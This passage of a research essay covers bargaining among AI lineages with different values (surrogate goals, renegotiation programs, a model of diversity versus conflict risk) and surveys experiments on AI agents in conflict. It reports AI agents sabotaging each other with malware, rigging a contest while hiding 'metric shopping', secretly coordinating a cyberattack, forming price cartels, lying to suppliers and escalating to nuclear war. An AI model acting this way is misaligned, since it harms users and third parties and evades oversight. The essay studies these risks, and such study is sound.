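The separate conversations prevent the model from detecting that it is responding to a surrogate threat. If it detected this, it would also recognize that the threat couldn't hurt the user, and might be less likely to give in.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Fine-tuning matched the models' normal responses most closely. The three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate many of the threats, so the three-step procedure gave results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

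A surrogate goal shouldn't affect what a model does when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested this with 1,216 situations in which money would burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire, and the model could prevent it. The three-step procedure changed how often models did so by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by slightly more than 5 when models reasoned step by step and more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on test results. The researchers concluded that the three-step procedure was the best overall.

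These results show that a model can copy its own pattern of responses to threats, but the pattern was partly artificial. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour. The models tested are now several generations old.

In the scenarios, a model could only give in or refuse. If Bob could also respond to hostile advertisements with his own campaign, the equivalent response to burnt money would be unclear. The experiment also didn't include an Alice who could choose between the two threats, so it couldn't show whether a real threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to switch threats.

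### Programs that renegotiate

An SPI can also take effect after the parties' demands have clashed. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who bargain through computer programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program works out what would happen if each side followed its original strategy. If the outcome would be wasteful, the program proposes one that is better for both sides, and they adopt it if their proposals match.

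DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands that its own values make up 50% of the mix. B demands 80% for its values and will set off a doomsday device that destroys everything if A refuses. If they use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to seize power without using a doomsday device.

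The programs might propose different improvements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each one name a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player can, without weakening its bargaining position, guarantee itself at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. A player that does this ends up no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other side's demands.

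In one example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, no meeting happens and both people get nothing. With renegotiation, the assistants can settle on the third slot instead. Each person then gets 1, the same as if their assistant had accepted the other person's favourite.

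If A will fall back only on outcomes that give B no more than B would have got by conceding, B can't gain by holding out for a better fallback.

The worse it would be to concede, the less useful the guarantee is. If A and B can demand only 40 or 60 and a clash leaves both with nothing, the guarantee gives each at least 40. If each could demand all 100, conceding would leave it with nothing, so the guaranteed minimum would be lower than the 35 each expects from an ordinary war. The guarantee is most useful against outcomes worse than losing everything, such as a doomsday device or the creation of vast suffering. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their method can't generally guarantee either side more than it would get by conceding.

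The proof assumes that each player knows what every outcome is worth to the other, can read the other's program exactly and chooses its own program independently. Each must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and must choose to renegotiate even when doing so wouldn't change its expected payoff.

DiGiovanni reports that the published version of the program also has a flaw, because it offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, including one that has become more aggressive because it has less to lose. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but nobody has formally confirmed it yet. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that readable code could also make aggressive commitments more attractive.

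### Demanding more when conflict costs less

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and AI systems might likewise demand more if they expect an SPI to make any conflict less harmful. A lineage will therefore need assurance that taking part won't lead its rival to demand more.

DiGiovanni describes two ways to define this. Under participation independence, B makes the same demand whether or not A takes part. But B might meet this condition by demanding 60 in either case because it expected A to take part, when it would have demanded only 50 if it had known that A wouldn't. If A then refused, B's extra 10 could cause a real war. Foreknowledge independence prevents this by requiring B to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known that A wouldn't take part. Researchers haven't settled whether this stricter condition is necessary.

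Like Friendly in its dealings with Clippy, B would have to prove what it would have done in other circumstances. A surrogate goal might make this easier. If B handed all its bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal, A might only need to check that the successor had that goal. The successor would care about surrogate threats, so it would have no reason to raise its demands just because those threats were harmless to B.

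Checking an AI system's goals requires a deep understanding of how it makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proposes token games partly because others can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises. Courts could enforce such promises, or a player that broke one could lose its reputation. But AI lineages with their own armies might have no court above them. The lineage that lost the lottery for the hardware would get nothing but could expect 35 from starting the war, so it would be tempted to fight unless it had already given up the means.

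A and B might also fail to agree on which SPI to use, since each will prefer a different one. In their random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments generally made this choice harder, because a payment that benefits one player comes from the other. This dispute may be less dangerous than the original one, since any of the SPIs could be much better than war. But if each side insisted on its own favourite, they would still face the original conflict.

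### Decisions that rule these methods out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but warns that people or earlier AI systems might make that impossible. For example, developers who wanted to prevent misalignment might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. They would have to word it carefully, since a misaligned system might try to use the exception to make other changes.

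A surrogate goal may also fail if a lineage adopts it after committing itself to a high demand. The system that chose the demand didn't care about the surrogate threats it might provoke, so rivals could suspect it of demanding more than it otherwise would have, and refuse to cooperate. If so, lineages would have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, but a lineage in a commitment race might not wait to do so.

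Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models would make such mistakes, for instance by recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how researchers might do this. AI systems may not solve the theoretical problems for themselves in time, since DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. Center on Long-Term Risk estimated in 2026 that the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time researchers were working on these problems.

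### Whether lineages with different values could use them

SPIs suit lineages with different values because each side judges an improvement only by its own values. In the Chicken example, the drivers never have to compare one driver's payoff with the other's. A lineage that wants bliss and one that wants untouched forests could therefore adopt an SPI without agreeing on how much forest a given amount of bliss is worth, or on what would be fair.

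The AI systems would still need ways to read or enforce each other's commitments. Rival developers could agree on common technical standards for this while giving their systems different moral views. These standards would preserve more of the hedge that diversity provides than common guidelines about fairness would.

Compensation could be harder to arrange. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer value to each other without loss, and that each extra unit is worth the same to them. This is roughly true of two lineages that both want as much computing power as possible. But an easygoing lineage that already had everything it needed would hardly benefit from more hardware, so a rival would have to compensate it some other way.

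Spite is a more serious obstacle than a difference in values. Suppose the first driver in the Chicken example counts every unit the second driver gets as a loss of half a unit. If the first driver dares and the second swerves, the original payoffs of 5 and 1 are worth 4.5 to the first driver. The new payoffs of 5 and 3 are worth only 3.5, so the agreement is no longer safe for that driver. A threatener might also refuse to switch to a surrogate threat because it wants its target to suffer.

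A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) also protects only the parties to it and whatever they care about. If Bob cares about animals, a surrogate goal could lead Alice to burn money instead of hurting them. But if two lineages settled their dispute with a very detailed simulated war, the simulated soldiers might be able to suffer. If neither lineage cared about that, the agreement would still count as an SPI.

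## What do present AI systems do when their aims collide?

Present AI systems often fight when their instructions clash, even when they are copies of one model with the same values. Researchers have varied the tasks, roles and number of AI agents in a conflict, but hardly anyone has tested whether lasting differences in values make conflict worse.

### Copies with clashing instructions

The clearest case is an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each converting the same software to a different language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested. Copies of every model tested sabotaged one another with increasingly aggressive malware while protecting their own work. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

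Some episodes ended by force, when one copy locked the others out. In others, all but one copy gave up, or all three accepted a truce. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one copy locked the others out first, then lifted the lockout and agreed to a truce. The winner could be generous because a lockout is easy to undo, but a lineage that had destroyed its rival's data centres couldn't undo the damage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

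Copies often made peace once they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide, though lineages with their own armies might have nobody to ask.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies settled the matter themselves with a tournament that the fastest version of the software would win. This resembles the proposal that AI systems should replace a war with a harmless contest and accept the result. But the copy working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral and still favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers conceded gracefully, but in doing so they abandoned what their users had asked for.

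These fights broke out between copies with the same values, so they aren't evidence against diversity. Their shared values may have helped the copies reach a truce afterwards, but nobody can tell, because Anthropic didn't run the same test with models from different developers.

### When copies fail together

Sameness also causes problems. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so they often make the same mistake. Anthropic had copies play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. In another test, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

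Copies can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers avoided a price war, so their customers would have paid more.

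*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a score for how similarly they had behaved on a set of test questions. The agents usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperated more as the score rose. This fits the idea that an agent can treat its own choice as a guide to what a similar agent will do. It also suggests that agents from very different lineages might cooperate less, although the score measured similarity in behaviour, not values.

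Diverse lineages might correct one another's mistakes, but only if they listen to whoever knows something the rest don't. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A lineage with an unusual but correct moral view might have the same trouble getting others to listen.

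A real incident shows how a failure can spread among agents from one developer. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson's 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board. They then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, so ordinary deployments may be safer.

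Anderson concludes that when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same, so a model's monitor should come from a different family of models. This is a modest form of the diversity hedge, because the second system can raise an alarm but isn't given the means to fight the first.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

The strongest evidence about threats comes from a war game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and at the same time chose what it would actually do, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

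Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. Eight of the options were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly.

Refusal is meant to discourage threats, but in Payne's games the targets refused and the threats continued, which is the most dangerous combination.

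Restraint didn't protect a player either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude and Gemini had relied on its record of restraint and were surprised.

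When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it reached the lower nuclear levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. This supports the worry that lineages can't safely predict each other's behaviour in a major crisis from their minor dealings.

Models were no less aggressive when they played against copies of themselves. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Payne suggests that the Claude copies escalated quickly because each found the other's threats credible, though a single game is weak evidence for that.

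The models were playing roles that Payne had written. One leader liked taking risks, and some scenarios cast a player as a declining power with a last chance to act. Every game had a winner, and no model suffered the consequences of the destruction. A model may have written what a leader in a thriller would do. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the plot may explain some of the deadlines' effect. And the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with such a replacement, and only Gemini ever chose all-out war deliberately.

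### More players and the chance to talk

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to test what makes war more likely. In each round, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Players have the same preferences as Fearon's two gunslingers, from best to worst: attacking while the others do nothing, peace, a war in which everyone attacks, and being attacked while doing nothing.

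Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played each of four versions of the game 20 times, for 320 games in total. The right-hand column is derived from Chupilkin's counts of how many players attacked in each war.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Players who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% | 49% |
| Three players | 81.3% | 62% |
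| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 83% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 26% |

Some of the increase with three players is arithmetic, because one attacker is enough to start a war and a third player adds another possible attacker. But each player was also more likely to attack, and the models' private reasoning focused more on the danger that another player would strike first. This is evidence that a multipolar world is less stable, at least when striking first brings a large advantage.

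All the players in each game ran on the same model, so Chupilkin increased the number of actors without increasing the number of value systems. The result is therefore not evidence about how differences in values affect conflict. It counts against giving every lineage its own army, but leaves open whether AIs with many different values could live peacefully under one government.

Just the prospect of exchanging messages seems to have made the players in Chupilkin's games more willing to wait. Players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, but most of the reduction in war had already appeared in the first round, when 33 of the games with messages ended in war, compared with 51 of those without. Chupilkin instead credits the messages themselves, which let players signal their intentions and return each other's restraint.

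Knowing when the game would end did more harm than anything else. In the last round, a player has no future cooperation to lose by attacking. The other player expects this and so has a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two lineages would rarely know exactly when their dealings would end, but a lineage that expected a rival to overpower it next year would be in a similar position.

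An average of 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war across the four versions of the game, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet kept the peace in every two-player game of unknown length, whether or not it could send messages. But 30% of its three-player games ended in war, as did all of its games in the version where it knew the number of rounds. A lineage that seems peaceful in one setting may therefore not be peaceful in another.

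*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested the effects of concentrated power using eleven models, with groups of four agents sharing a limited resource for up to twelve rounds. When one agent had a dominant position, such as the right to take its share first, the survival rate fell by 64.9% on average. The other agents had no way to punish the dominant one or form a coalition against it, as weaker lineages might.

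### Agents with values written into their instructions

One study, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did vary agents' values. It simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to earn enough each day at one of three factories to stay alive. They could give resources away, or attack another agent to remove it and take what it had. The researchers wrote instructions that made agents embrace or reject one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence (caring for the people one deals with often) or power (controlling people and resources).

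When every agent rejected benevolence, the population soon collapsed. Some agents then hid their intentions from weaker neighbours before attacking them. One demanded resources with a threat and attacked soon after its target refused. Emphasising power kept the population low and came with more betrayal and deception. But rejecting power made the community more fragile, so agents that want less control aren't always safer.

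In the collapsing communities, every agent had been given the same value instruction. These communities failed because of what the agents valued, and their agreement didn't help. This fits the argument that spite and similar preferences are more dangerous than differences in values alone.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the instructions to only some of the agents. The population's prospects changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents were told to reject benevolence, or when about three-quarters were told to emphasize power. If the one-quarter threshold applied to AI lineages, one or two bad ones among five might be enough to ruin the rest. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the thresholds depend on the model and that they designed the community as a stress test, with scarce resources and no police. They did not measure how conflict changes as two groups' values move further apart.

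*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes a little closer to that question by varying how much two agents stood to gain from the same thing. When the difference between their potential gains was small, both held back and behaved alike, but as it grew, they switched abruptly to each doing what was best for itself. The agents wanted the same thing to different degrees, though, so the result doesn't apply to lineages that want different things.

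### Bargaining over a road

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) shows how much an agent's attitude matters when an obvious deal is available. One agent represented self-driving cars and another represented human drivers. Each claimed a share of the road, and they had five rounds to make claims that added up to no more than the whole. If they failed, each group received a share in proportion to its traffic.

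The agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. Pairs told to seek a fair division agreed in 99–100% of trials, while pairs told to bargain aggressively for as much as possible agreed in only about 30%. Mixed pairs had agreement rates in between.

All 330 failures were bargaining failures in the strict sense. Shares lost 10% of their value with each round of delay, so after five rounds the proportional shares were worth only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of their full value. Both agents knew this rule, and each would have been about 50% better off if they had agreed on the same shares in the first round.

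The two groups also reached agreement less often when they had equal traffic (57.5% of the time) than when one had more. This is surprising, because an even split should be easy to find. It suggests that an obvious compromise isn't enough to produce agreement if both sides open with high demands.

Pressure often made the conflict worse. In every failed trial, at least one agent raised its claim just after the other had criticised its position or pressed it to back down. This happened in only 2.7% of the trials that ended in agreement, though Zhou and colleagues point out that failed trials lasted longer and so gave it more chances to happen. In one failed trial, the agents' combined claims grew from 105% of the road to 142%.

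Both agents ran on Gemma3-12B, a model small enough for the researchers' mobile workstation. The agents had rival interests in the same good and, when both were aggressive, instructions to pursue those interests hard. The study is good evidence that instructions can turn a simple division into a damaging failure, but it doesn't show how systems with different moral views would behave.

### Training agents to beat their rivals

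Training can change an agent's behaviour more permanently than instructions can. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Researchers who study spite feared this kind of effect from rewarding agents for outperforming others.

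Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviour disappeared. The model was also worse at business than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to the test report *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on an overpriced membership.

This gives some support to the fear that scruples make a lineage easier to exploit. But Anthropic removed the business lessons and the hardening against hostile agents at the same time, so the model may have lost money because it lacked skill rather than because it was kinder.

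The next model, Claude Opus 5, was aggressive again. It set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Developers who want commercially successful agents may therefore be reluctant to train this behaviour away.

### One town, four developers

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of mixed lineages. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could work, talk, vote on laws and commit crimes. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town used a mixture of those four models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were identical in every town.

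| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium |

The best and worst outcomes both occurred in single-model towns, and the mixed town fell in between. A supporter of diversity as a hedge would expect this, since a single-model town depends on one set of dispositions. But the mixed town did slightly worse than the average single-model town, where five agents survived. Its agents voted more than those in any other town and agreed less, with barely half of their votes in favour of a proposal, whereas the Claude agents approved almost everything.

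Survival is also a poor measure of peace here. The GPT-5-mini agents died out with little violence because they failed to organise, while the Gemini agents all survived a crime wave that lasted the full 15 days. The models differ in ability as well as in values, and the table can't separate the effects of the two. Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and found similar patterns, but these figures come from one representative run of each.

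The most useful finding is that the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than among its own copies. A developer that tested a model only with its own copies would therefore not know how it would behave among others.

According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents in the towns could report a crime at the police station, but reports had no effect and no crime was punished. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether different lineages could live peacefully under a government that enforced its laws.

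### Temporary roles and lasting values

These experiments gave agents tasks or roles rather than lasting values, so the results could be either too alarming or too reassuring. They may be too alarming because researchers told agents to be aggressive, or built games in which a surprise attack was the best possible result. They may be too reassuring because an agent can drop a task. The copies of Claude that lost the tournament gave up their languages with little protest. A lineage of AI systems with lasting values about how the world should be might never give them up, and might build successors that share them.

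Values that come from instructions have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces temporary tendencies rather than deep commitments. When they tested it with questionnaires, the answers moved in the intended direction, but a model can give benevolent answers without being willing to give anything up to act benevolently.

Human experience is an unreliable guide to filling these gaps. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared groups of AI agents with people in classic experiments. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, eight of eleven models made first contributions close to those of people, but later rounds differed. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. An agreement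 between AI lineages that relied on punishment could fail if punishment likewise reduced cooperation.

In the missing experiment, researchers would train versions of one model to hold different values, so that the versions had equal abilities but kept their values across many tasks. Stastny and colleagues did something similar with standards of fairness, but only in very simple agents. Researchers would then compare pairs with the same values and pairs with different values, giving each kind both compatible and clashing tasks. If pairs with clashing tasks came into conflict 30% of the time when they shared values and 40% when they didn't, the difference in values would account for the extra 10 points, and only those points would count against diversity as a hedge.

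The experiment would also have to vary how the versions' aims differ. Two versions that needed the same computers for rival purposes might fight far more than two that needed different things. Each pair would need an available settlement that served both versions' aims better than fighting, as in the driving study, so that researchers could recognise a bargaining failure. Some pairs should be able to inspect each other's commitments and others not, since the case for peaceful settlement depends on that ability.

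Such a study would need about 350 contests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Chupilkin played 80 games of each version, and Payne played 21 in all.

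## How the hedge and the losses from conflict add up

Adding lineages improves the hedge against moral error but also creates more pairs that could fight. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the two effects combine.

Suppose each of $N$ lineages has good values with probability $p$, independently of the others, and each pair has a probability $r$ of ever getting into a catastrophic conflict. Peace is worth 1 if at least one lineage has good values and 0 if none does. A catastrophic conflict is worth $-k$. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance of lasting peace is

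$$S=(1-r)^{N(N-1)/2}$$

and the expected value of the future is

$$S\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]-k(1-S)$$

If $k$ is 0, conflict destroys everything of value but does no further harm. If $k$ is 1, conflict is as bad as a good future is good. Higher values of $k$ represent conflicts that create suffering, such as those in which threats are carried out.

The table uses a $p$ of 20% and an $r$ of 1%. Bold marks the best result for each $k$.

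| Lineages | At least one good | Lasting peace | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 0.36 | 0.35 | **0.26** | −0.64 |
| 3 | 49% | 97% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.18 | −2.50 |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −5.30 |
| 5 | 67% | 90% | 0.61 | **0.51** | −0.35 | −8.95 |
| 6 | 74% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.76 | −13.36 |
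| 7 | 79% | 81% | **0.64** | 0.45 | −1.26 | −18.39 |
| 8 | 83% | 75% | 0.63 | 0.38 | −1.82 | −23.90 |

Each new lineage adds less to the hedge than the one before, because a good lineage is more likely to exist already. Each new lineage also forms a pair with every existing one. The second lineage raises the chance of good values by 16 percentage points and creates one pair, while the eighth raises it by 4 points and creates seven.

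If conflict only destroys value, the exact number of lineages hardly matters, since any number from five to nine is worth at least 0.60. If $k$ is 10, two lineages produce a gain but five produce a loss. A single lineage is best once $k$ is above about 16.

Someone who is unsure about $k$ can use its average, because value falls linearly as $k$ rises. If there is a 90% chance that $k$ is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 100, the average is 10, so two lineages would be best. For anyone willing to average in this way, a small chance of extremely bad conflict can determine how many lineages are best.

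The best number of lineages depends just as heavily on the risk per pair:

| | $r=0.1\%$ | $r=1\%$ | $r=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| $k=1$ | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| $k=10$ | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| $k=100$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best number depends less on $p$, the chance that a lineage has good values. If $k$ is 1 and $r$ is 1%, the best number is five when $p$ is 10% or 20%, and four when $p$ is 50%.

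An $r$ of 1% is more optimistic than it sounds, because it covers the risk of war over the whole future. A pair with a 0.01% chance of war each year has about a 1% chance over a century and a 63% chance over 10,000 years. To keep the total risk near 1%, the lineages would have to end the danger fairly soon, for example by building a common successor.

The model may be too pessimistic because it treats every conflict as total. If the winner of a war took over an intact world, the result might be worth 0.20, the same as having a single lineage from the start. In that case, seven lineages would still be best, and having several could never be worse than having one.

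### Lineages that make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption is that lineages have good or bad values independently of one another. Current models have very similar values, even when rival companies in different countries built them.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked ten American and Chinese models what people should do in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. Each possible action expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. The rates at which any two models favoured each value correlated at 0.99 or higher. For pairs of human participants, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices also closely matched the average human's, so several such lineages would be more like copies of one typical person than several different people.

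*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with 1,649 Americans on trade-offs between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Measured as a volume in four dimensions, the models' priorities covered only about 2% of the range found among people. Measuring by volume makes the gap look larger than it is, and along any one dimension the models covered about 39% of the range. Still, helpfulness or autonomy came first for 37% of the people but for none of the models.

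Mitic and colleagues also calculated how well people could do by choosing the available model that best fitted their priorities. Choosing between two imaginary models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, would leave a 47% smaller shortfall than choosing among all 23 real ones. A few deliberately different AI lineages might likewise provide a better hedge than many similar ones.

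The similarity may increase as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that their training data was a major reason. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten newer models from nine developers all gave sanctity the lowest priority of five moral concerns, and eight gave authority the highest.

Agreement would do no harm if the models had all found the correct values, but they may share the same errors. On questions with known answers, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*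 (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how similar judgements can weaken a hedge. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different models, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if five or six employers had chosen independently. Twenty lineages that similar would hedge only as well as five or six independent ones, but they would form 190 pairs that could fight.

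Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the comparison probably overstates how many mistakes the models shared. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly notes that even independent models would tend to fail on the same hard questions, and that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on how difficult the questions are assumed to be.

To add shared mistakes to the model, suppose there is a chance $c$ that the lineages' values are either all good or all bad, and that otherwise they are independent. With $k$ at 1, raising $c$ from zero to 50% reduces the best number of lineages from five to four and the value from 0.51 to 0.31. If $c$ is 90%, the best number is two, but two lineages are worth barely more than one. With $k$ at 10, a $c$ of 50% is enough to make a single lineage best.

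Similar lineages might predict each other better and so be less likely to fight. But if either all of them had good values or none did, they would be worth only 0.20 even if they never fought, the same as a single lineage.

### How much a good lineage can secure

The model assumes that one good lineage is enough to make the future good. With equal shares and no trade, good lineages would control 20% of resources on average, regardless of the total number of lineages, so adding lineages would increase the danger without any expected benefit.

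A small share might still be enough for people to survive. In the forum draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each powerful AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. They think people would be safer with a large population of such systems, a tenth of them aligned, than under a single ruling system, because the aligned minority could defend people and people could join coalitions as small states do. This argument is stronger for survival than for achieving most of the future's possible value, which takes far more resources.

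Suppose good lineages that have to share power achieve only a fraction $s$ of the possible value, while a good lineage that ruled alone would achieve all of it. Having several lineages is then better than having one only if $s$ is above about 47% when $k = 1$, or above 31% when $k = 0$. Easygoing lineages could raise $s$ well beyond these levels, but successful extortion could push it below them, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

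### Which rivals are dangerous

Counting every pair may exaggerate the danger of having many lineages, because a weak lineage might not be able to start a catastrophic war. If only the two strongest could start one, the chance of peace would stay at 99% no matter how many smaller lineages there were. With $k$ at 10, ten lineages would then be worth 0.78, compared with −3.07 in the original model. But the smaller lineages would improve the hedge only if they were strong enough to bargain for what they valued.

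A larger number of strong powers might also keep the peace. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that with more powers, alliances overlap more and each power has less attention for any one rival. Suppose the risk per pair started at 1% with two lineages and fell in inverse proportion to the number of rivals each lineage had. The best number of lineages would rise from 5 to 14 if $k$ were 1, and from 2 to 6 if $k$ were 10. Other international relations scholars, most prominently Kenneth Waltz, argued that a world with two great powers was more stable.

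Having more rivals also makes it harder to seize sole power. If an attacker had an independent 80% chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating all four would be 41%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI system with more potential attackers has more reason to spend its resources on defence. But in Chupilkin's experiments, adding a third player made each player more likely to attack, so the risk per pair might rise instead. However, players in those games could not defend themselves.

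### Making failed bargains less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement could reduce $k$ without reducing the number of lineages. If it reduced $k$ from 10 to 1, the best number of lineages would rise from two to five and the value from 0.26 to 0.51.

Such improvements are meant not to make lineages more willing to risk conflict. If one did, it would still be worthwhile as long as $r$ stayed below about 7.6%. Above that, even the best number of lineages would be worth less than two were before the change.

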